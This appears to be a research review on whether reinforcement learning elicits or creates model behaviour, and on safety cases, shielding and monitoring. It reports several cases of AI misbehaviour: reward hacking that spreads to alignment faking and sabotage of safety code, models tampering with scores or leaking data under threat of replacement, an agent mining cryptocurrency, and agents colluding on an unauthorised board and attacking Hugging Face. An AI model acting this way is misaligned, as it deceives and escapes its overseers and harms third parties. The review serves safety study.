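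Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. The pass rates support this well for the problems they tested, but part of their more direct evidence is limited. They measured how likely a base model was to produce the trained model's answers using only 16 answers from each model to two problems. Their claim also covers only the methods they tested. They suggest that training on a larger scale, or with repeated interaction between the model and an environment, might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of exercises.

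They found that *distillation* did extend what a model could solve. In distillation, a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model, so it receives information it did not have to find for itself.

### How a rare behaviour can take over

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a more precise way to state the disagreement. They define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can produce in practice with limited attempts and computing. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes a behaviour within this set more reliable, and *creates* one if it adds a new behaviour to the set. By this definition, training probably created SGCRL's ability to move the block, since a random policy never succeeded at it.

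Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The best possible policy under such a penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability in the starting model, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model cheats in one of every 10,000 attempts, and cheating earns 1 more than anything else it does.

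| Penalty strength β | Share of attempts that are cheating in the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 0.12 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

A small change in β can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one, even though the model has learned nothing new. Li and Liu use this to explain why behaviour may seem to change suddenly, but their position paper does not test the formula in experiments. The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but not how long training takes to reach it.

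The penalty may matter little in practice. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the penalty. Under the formula, a penalty this weak would let almost any better-rewarded behaviour take over, however rare it was at first. The main limit is then whether training ever samples that behaviour.

### What this means for prediction

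If reinforcement learning mostly elicits behaviour the starting model already shows occasionally, developers can sample that model many times to find such behaviours, then ask which of them the reward would favour. This suits forecasts like SimHack's, which need little knowledge of how training changes the network.

Sampling can still miss behaviours that matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps of 512 answers). If the starting model does something once in a million answers, about five examples should appear during training, even if training does not make the behaviour more common. Checking 10,000 answers before training would have only a 1% chance of finding it. People also have to recognise the behaviour, and the starting model may behave differently under another prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that one Qwen model averaged 0% on five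 maths benchmarks with DeepSeek's prompt format and 38.2% with no format.

If reinforcement learning creates abilities, even a very large sample from the starting model may contain no sign of them. This problem is most likely with agents that use tools. Suppose a task requires ten steps in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would see it succeed before training. But if training rewards each step separately, the model could learn all ten. Li and Liu describe such behaviours as lying behind a barrier, and argue that search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps can help a model get past it. A forecaster would then need to know how the training process finds and rewards new behaviour, much as Bastankhah and colleagues argue.

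### Reward hacking that spread

Training can also change behaviour that has no direct connection to the reward. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The experiment had three stages:

1. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training on invented documents or through its prompt.
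2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on programming exercises from Anthropic's real training, choosing exercises where the cheats would work.
3. They tested whether it also misbehaved in situations that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.

The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on the other tests became sharply worse at the same point in training. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It had received no training or instructions to do either.

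The researchers then found that preventing the model from cheating stopped the spread. They also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Most of the misconduct therefore depended both on the cheating and on whether the model had learned to cheat in a context that made cheating wrong.

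The researchers had expected the cheating, because they had supplied both the methods and the opportunity, but they describe the spread as surprising. It had some precedent, since other researchers had found earlier in 2025 that training a model on a narrow harmful task could make it misbehave much more widely.

The comparison with runs where the model could not cheat is good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the spread from cheating to other bad conduct in these models. But pretraining probably contributed by linking the two. Someone who looked only at the reward and the exercises would have had little reason to expect the model to talk differently about its goals. The experiment also does not show how often this spread would happen if nobody had told the model how to cheat.

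*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents does not inoculate it against misalignment from reward hacking. In Anthropic's experiment, after ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A forecast of its behaviour as an agent based on the chat tests would have been wrong.

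### Misconduct prompted by background information

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful actions that are not needed to earn the reward. The researchers trained eight models on ordinary programming problems and rewarded code that passed the tests. Before each problem, the model also saw a system prompt containing instructions and information. One such prompt said that a file recorded the model's performance and that developers might abandon the model if it did badly. The researchers then checked the model's code for actions such as changing the recorded scores, deleting files or sending out private data.

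The study used 108 prompts. A third told the model to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background information. A prompt scored 100 if the model produced at least one risky output during training and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Explicit instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
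| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The scores do not measure how often each model misbehaved. If each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing risky code, a run of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one risky output. A model can therefore score high even if it misbehaves in very few outputs.

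The scores also do not show that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. In one case, where the prompt explicitly called for leaking data, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of risky outputs at each training step. When they rewarded only correct code, the share fell rapidly, because the model tended to write purely harmful code that did not solve the problem and so earned no reward. When they added a reward for following instructions, the share rose. The model was already producing risky outputs near the start of training, and the reward determined whether they became rarer or more common.

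How the model received the information had a surprisingly large effect. In another test, the researchers put the background information in a file that the model could find while looking for the programming problem. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 3.3 to 84.2, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.8 to 69.2. The reasoning models had tended to ignore the system prompt, but as agents they read the file and acted on it. A developer who tested them only with system prompts would have badly underestimated the risk.

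The researchers designed the conditions in these demonstrations to bring out misconduct. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current practice.

### Two unplanned incidents

Some cases have come to light outside experiments of this kind. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers where a team connected with Alibaba was training ROME, a language-model agent, to carry out tasks with software tools. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in. When they compared the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also used some of the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task it had been given.

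The mining was clearly unforeseen, and the matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible. The developers describe the mining as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. But the timing shows only that the mining happened during training, not that training made it more likely. The starting model may already have had a small chance of mining, which became noticeable only because the agent ran so many episodes.

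The second incident happened in July 2026, during an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's agents. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack to a large group of the company's agents. OpenAI reached this conclusion four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

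METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

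OpenAI was testing cyber abilities, so it had reason to expect hacking attempts. It did not foresee that the agents would communicate with each other and attack a real company. Their focus on the scoring would make sense if reinforcement learning had taught them to pursue high scores, but evaluating a finished model cannot separate the effects of that training from those of pretraining, the instructions or the messages from other agents. Researchers could test this by placing copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning in the same closed environment, with and without contact between agents, and comparing how often each group tried to get out.

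## How could an understood mechanism support a safety claim?

Bastankhah and colleagues used their explanation of SGCRL to try to make an agent safer. If the agent seeks places that resemble its goal, it should avoid places that resemble the goal least. In the four-room maze, they set the vector of every state in one room to the negative of the goal's vector, which gave the room a goal similarity of −1. The agent avoided that room during training and in later tests, and still found a way to the goal.

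The result held whether they changed the top-right or the bottom-left room, and they did not add a penalty or block the agent's path. An engineer who did not know that goal similarity drives this agent would have had no reason to edit those vectors, so in this case the explanation led directly to a way of controlling the agent's behaviour.

### How far one can trust the avoidance

Bastankhah and colleagues present this as "safety-aware exploration" in their abstract, but call the experiments preliminary in the main text. They report that the agent systematically avoided the room, but they don't give a rate or prove a limit on how often it might enter.

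Their theory suggests why such a limit would be hard to prove. Designers can make an ordinary penalty as large as they like, but the inner product of two vectors of length 1 cannot fall below −1. Suppose the marked room takes five steps to cross, the region beyond it has a goal similarity of 0.9, and the only other route runs through places with a similarity of 0. If Theorem 1 held exactly and γ were 0.99, the agent would accept a detour of up to 10 steps, but crossing the room would score higher than any longer detour. The experiment did not test this because the four-room maze has a reasonably short way round.

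The agent's randomness is another problem. A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and with vectors of length 1 the scores cannot differ by more than 2. With four actions and a temperature of 0.5, the agent takes even the worst action at least 0.6% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, this minimum falls below one in a billion, but the lower temperature also changes how the agent explores.

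The agent may also have to enter the room before learning to avoid it. Engineers can set the room's vectors in advance, but the critic learns from experience which actions lead there. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulation, but not if the first visit could injure someone.

Finally, somebody has to know about the hazard and be able to describe it as a set of states. This is easy when the hazard is a room. It would have been much harder for the robot arm that punched the lid of a box, because nobody had thought of punching, and the danger depended on how the arm moved as well as where it was.

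### Limiting actions without explaining them

Engineers can already restrict an agent without knowing why it behaves as it does. In constrained reinforcement learning, they define a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not guarantee that any particular episode will be safe. If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per episode, the agent may still collide in one episode out of ten.

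Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used method of this kind in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They proved that after each update the expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the limit and δ is the largest change in the policy that one update allows. The number ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any state, compared with the old policy.

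With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, the second term is 140. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing in this example. The proof also assumes that each update solves its optimisation problem exactly. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that approximation errors kept the method from fully meeting its limits in nearly all of their test environments.

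*Shielding*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), gives a stronger guarantee. The designers write a safety rule in formal logic and build a simplified model of the environment. A program then finds the states from which the agent can always keep the rule, whatever the environment does. During training and afterwards, the shield replaces any action that would take the agent out of those states.

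For example, suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and must stop before it reaches a person. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3 metres in that time, so the shield has to act when they are 5 metres apart. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the shield has to act at 6.25 metres. A shield still set to 5 metres would act too late, even though the proof contained no mistake.

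| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | A limit on expected cost after each update, which may be very loose | Exact updates; a cost that captures the harm |
| Shielding | The agent never breaks the rule, even during training | A model that covers everything the environment may do; accurate sensors; a safe starting state |
| Marking a room in SGCRL | Nothing proven | A hazard that engineers can mark; an agent that follows goal similarity; an acceptable way round |

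Understanding how an agent explores can help engineers foresee how it will respond to a shield, though they don't need that understanding to keep it out of a room if they can build a reliable shield. In Bastankhah and colleagues' simple model, the agent knew where every action would lead. If a shield blocked a doorway without updating that knowledge, the states behind the door would never enter the training data and would keep their high goal similarity. The theory predicts that the agent would keep pushing at the doorway. A standard SGCRL agent should instead learn from experience that pushing there leads nowhere, and treat the shield like a wall. Engineers could test this prediction before relying on the shield.

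### What a safety case contains

To claim that a robot is safe, engineers have to combine such measures and show that together they are enough. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries, they do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

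A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a lift will not fall, and the evidence might be test results showing that each of its five cables can hold the full weight. The argument is that the lift falls only if all five cables break, which is very unlikely. But this argument would fail if all five could rust at the same time, even if the test results were accurate.

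*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes scope as part of a safety case, meaning the system and conditions that the case covers. It applies safety cases to the development of AI systems, including training, as well as to deployment. This matters for agents that explore, because they can do harm before there is a finished policy to test.

Different safety arguments need different kinds of knowledge. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four: that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A shield supports a control argument. An explanation of what the agent seeks is more useful for arguing that it is trustworthy.

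An online guide, also titled *Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of safety case, which match the two kinds of mechanistic account. An *understanding* case relies on analysing the final model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. An *incentives* case uses the training process to argue that the system pursues the intended goal, so it has to address goal misgeneralisation. Bastankhah and colleagues' theorems could contribute to an incentives case, and the work on Sokoban agents could contribute to an understanding case.

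### A sketch for a warehouse robot

Suppose engineers use SGCRL to train a wheeled robot to find its way to a packing station. They train it at night in an empty warehouse, then fix its weights and use it during the day. People work in the loading bay, so the engineers mark the bay's states with the negative of the goal's vector. They claim that, with these weights and this floor plan, the robot will enter the occupied bay on fewer than one in 100,000 trips.

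| Step in the argument | Support from the theory | What engineers must test | What would void the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineers have marked every state in the bay | None | Whether the robot's position readings are right along the edge of the bay | A reading that places the robot outside when it is inside |
| 2. The robot seeks goal similarity | Theorem 1, approximately | Whether the robot's route changes when they edit vectors in harmless places | The robot repeatedly heads for places with low goal similarity |
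| 3. Another route always scores higher than the bay | Theorem 1 lets them compare routes | Which way the robot goes when they block some aisles | A blockage that makes the detour longer than any they tested |
| 4. In training, the robot loses interest in places it has searched | Theorem 2, under its assumptions | Whether goal similarity falls across the searched floor | Goal similarity stays high in a searched area |
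| 5. A separate brake stops the robot at the entrance to the bay | None | Stopping distance with a full load and on a wet floor | The robot takes longer to stop than they assumed |

The theory helps most with steps 2 and 3. It identifies a quantity the engineers can measure before the robot moves, and predicts how changing that quantity should affect the robot's route. Without the theory, they could only record where the robot had gone and hope it would keep going there.

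Step 4 matters because a robot that keeps returning to the same area near the bay has more chances to enter the bay. Before training starts, the engineers need to rescale every vector to length 1 and check how similar each part of the warehouse is to the goal. Even then, Theorem 2's assumptions do not fully hold for a robot that discovers the warehouse gradually, so the test in that row is essential.

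None of the theorems gives a failure rate, so the figure of one in 100,000 has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the robot tries to enter the bay on one trip in 1,000, and the brake fails to stop one attempt in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the robot would enter the bay on one trip in a million. But if the robot's policy and its brake use the same position sensor, one wrong reading could cause both to fail. Giving the brake its own sensor would strengthen this safety case more than another theorem about exploration would.

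The engineers can use the last column of the table to decide when to stop relying on the case. For example, if someone stacks pallets across an aisle, step 3 no longer holds, even if the robot has performed perfectly until then. The engineers would then have to take the robot out of service or test the new layout. An observer who knew only the robot's past record would have no particular reason to worry about pallets far from the bay.

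The sketch covers only the harm the engineers have named and does not address whether the robot might learn to ram doors open or push crates ahead of it. SGCRL's theory gives little help with such movements, so the engineers would need other safeguards, such as limits on speed and force.

### What testing alone can establish

The engineers could ignore the theory and simply test the finished robot. If it completes n independent trips without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

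(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 10,000 trips without a failure, p is about 0.0003, so the result is still compatible with about 300 failures in a million trips. To support the claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 trips, the robot would need about 300,000 trips without a failure. At ten minutes a trip, that would take one robot almost six years of nonstop driving.

The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent. Suppose the engineers reuse 100 warehouse layouts for all 10,000 trips, and the layout largely determines whether the robot fails. They then have closer to 100 independent tests, which lower the upper limit only to about 3%.

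The result covers one trained robot, not the training method. If the engineers train robots from five seeds and none is dangerous, then at the same confidence level, up to 45% of future seeds could still produce a dangerous robot. This is a practical concern because Liu and colleagues' five seeds produced different ways of moving a block.

The upper limit no longer applies if training continues, because the policy is no longer the one the engineers tested. Even one more update could matter because of policy churn. The limit also stops applying if conditions change in a way that affects failures, such as new shelving or a different load.

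OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests before restoring limited access. It attributes part of the risk to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Testing the model on short tasks would therefore provide little evidence about the risk in long ones.

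Understanding the mechanism can make each test more informative. Suppose the engineers have good evidence that the robot can enter the bay only when its route passes the entrance, and that its route does so on one trip in 50. They could stage 10,000 passes in the test area. If the robot never went in, the upper limit would be 0.0003 per pass, or about 0.000006 per trip. That is below the one in 100,000 they need, and it takes one thirtieth of the tests they would otherwise have to run.

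This saving holds only if the explanation is right. If the robot could also reach the bay through a side door the engineers had overlooked, the 10,000 tests would provide no evidence about that route. The staged passes would also have to resemble those in normal use, and the estimate of one trip in 50 would need its own evidence.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover three areas:

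- **Alignment:** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting tests, review the training exercises, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment:** They should isolate models in secure environments and use versions of the models from training to search for ways out.
- **Monitoring:** They should watch agents' actions live, keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

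OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim to have a finished method. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Bastankhah and colleagues raise a similar concern that people cannot rely on systems whose new behaviour they cannot predict.

The guidelines respond to this mainly with safeguards that do not require developers to know why a model behaves as it does. Isolation and action monitoring could work the same way whether an agent was pursuing a high score or had picked up a bad habit from its training data. Understanding has its clearest role after something has gone wrong. The headings that the blogger thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include finding the root cause of a misalignment incident and analysing earlier training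 runs. Such analysis could help developers anticipate problems, but no heading covers explaining what a model will learn from a planned run.

thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is the reliance on lists of risks. A developer can show that it has dealt with every risk on a list, but that does not show that the list is complete. Behaviour that nobody has foreseen is exactly what such a list would leave out.

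OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company had barred internet access for this training and added other safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had nevertheless found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A control argument also depends on knowledge of the computers that contain the agent.

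By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It said that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on security and isolation during training. OpenAI expects to rely more on alignment as models gain wider access during deployment. Understanding a model's mechanisms would then matter more too, because a model that employees or customers use for real work cannot stay in a sealed environment.

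Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could determine when developers must make a safety case, but two models with the same perplexity may behave very differently.

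### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof could cover every situation, while tests cover only a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried to build such proofs from explanations of trained networks. It studied small transformers that read a short list of numbers and had to output the largest, and it proved lower limits on their accuracy across every possible list.

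The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. These models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention, so a researcher can measure how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of about 2,000 pairs, then use the weakest results to cover many lists at once.

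Gross and colleagues tested how well 102 proof strategies carried over to models trained with 151 different seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The quality of a proof is therefore also a measure of the explanation behind it. If an explanation sounds convincing but gives only a useless limit, it must have left out something important.

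The main obstacle was small errors that the explanation did not cover. Suppose ten unexplained parts of a network can each shift an answer's score by up to 0.2. In practice, many shifts would cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where all ten push the same way, for a total of 2. If the correct answer leads by only 1.5, the proof fails even if the model is always right. A larger network would have many more such errors to add up.

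In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking the proof took about a third of the time needed to try every input. Explanations from earlier research gave them no useful lower limit on accuracy. Even the better explanation did not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks, which had learned the same small task.

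Proofs about agents are also harder because an agent's actions determine which states it visits, whereas a list-reading model's output does not affect which list it sees next. Suppose engineers prove that their robot picks a safe action in 99.99% of all possible states. The robot might still spend much of its time in the remaining 0.01%, particularly if those states resemble its goal. A useful proof would have to cover the states the robot can reach, which requires a model of the warehouse like the one a shield uses.

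A proof about a trained network also comes too late to protect anyone during training. That protection would require a result about the learning algorithm, such as a limit on how often an SGCRL agent can enter a marked room while it learns, but nobody has proved one.

### When the explanation is incomplete

Critics can reasonably object that explanations of neural networks are too incomplete to support a safety claim. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain only part of a small Sokoban network, and current language models are vastly larger. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. An explanation could even reduce safety if engineers removed a safeguard or ran fewer tests because of it.

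This objection is convincing against a claim such as "this agent will never do anything harmful". To support that claim, engineers would have to know that the unexplained parts of the network contain nothing dangerous. The objection is less convincing against narrower claims, because engineers may be able to test whether a partial explanation is adequate for their particular purpose.

For example, the engineers could use an explanation to build an alarm. If they can decode the robot's planned route from its memory, they can stop the robot whenever the route enters the bay. They can measure how often the alarm misses a dangerous route or goes off for a safe one without understanding the whole network. Howe's false alarms showed that such a signal can fail when conditions change, so the engineers would have to repeat the measurements after each change to the robot or its surroundings.

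OpenAI already monitors its models' internal activity in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check this activity at every token a model produces. If they detect a possible problem, they pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

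Such a system supports a limited but testable claim that it detects a certain share of known kinds of misconduct within a certain time. This may not be enough for an agent that can do serious damage in a few minutes. The system may also miss misconduct unlike anything its developers used to build or test it.

A partial explanation can also be enough to reject a safety claim. If engineers find that their robot's critic gives the loading bay a high score, they have a good reason to keep the robot out of service, even if they understand little else about it. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because the CoinRun agent's behaviour did not always match its critic's scores.
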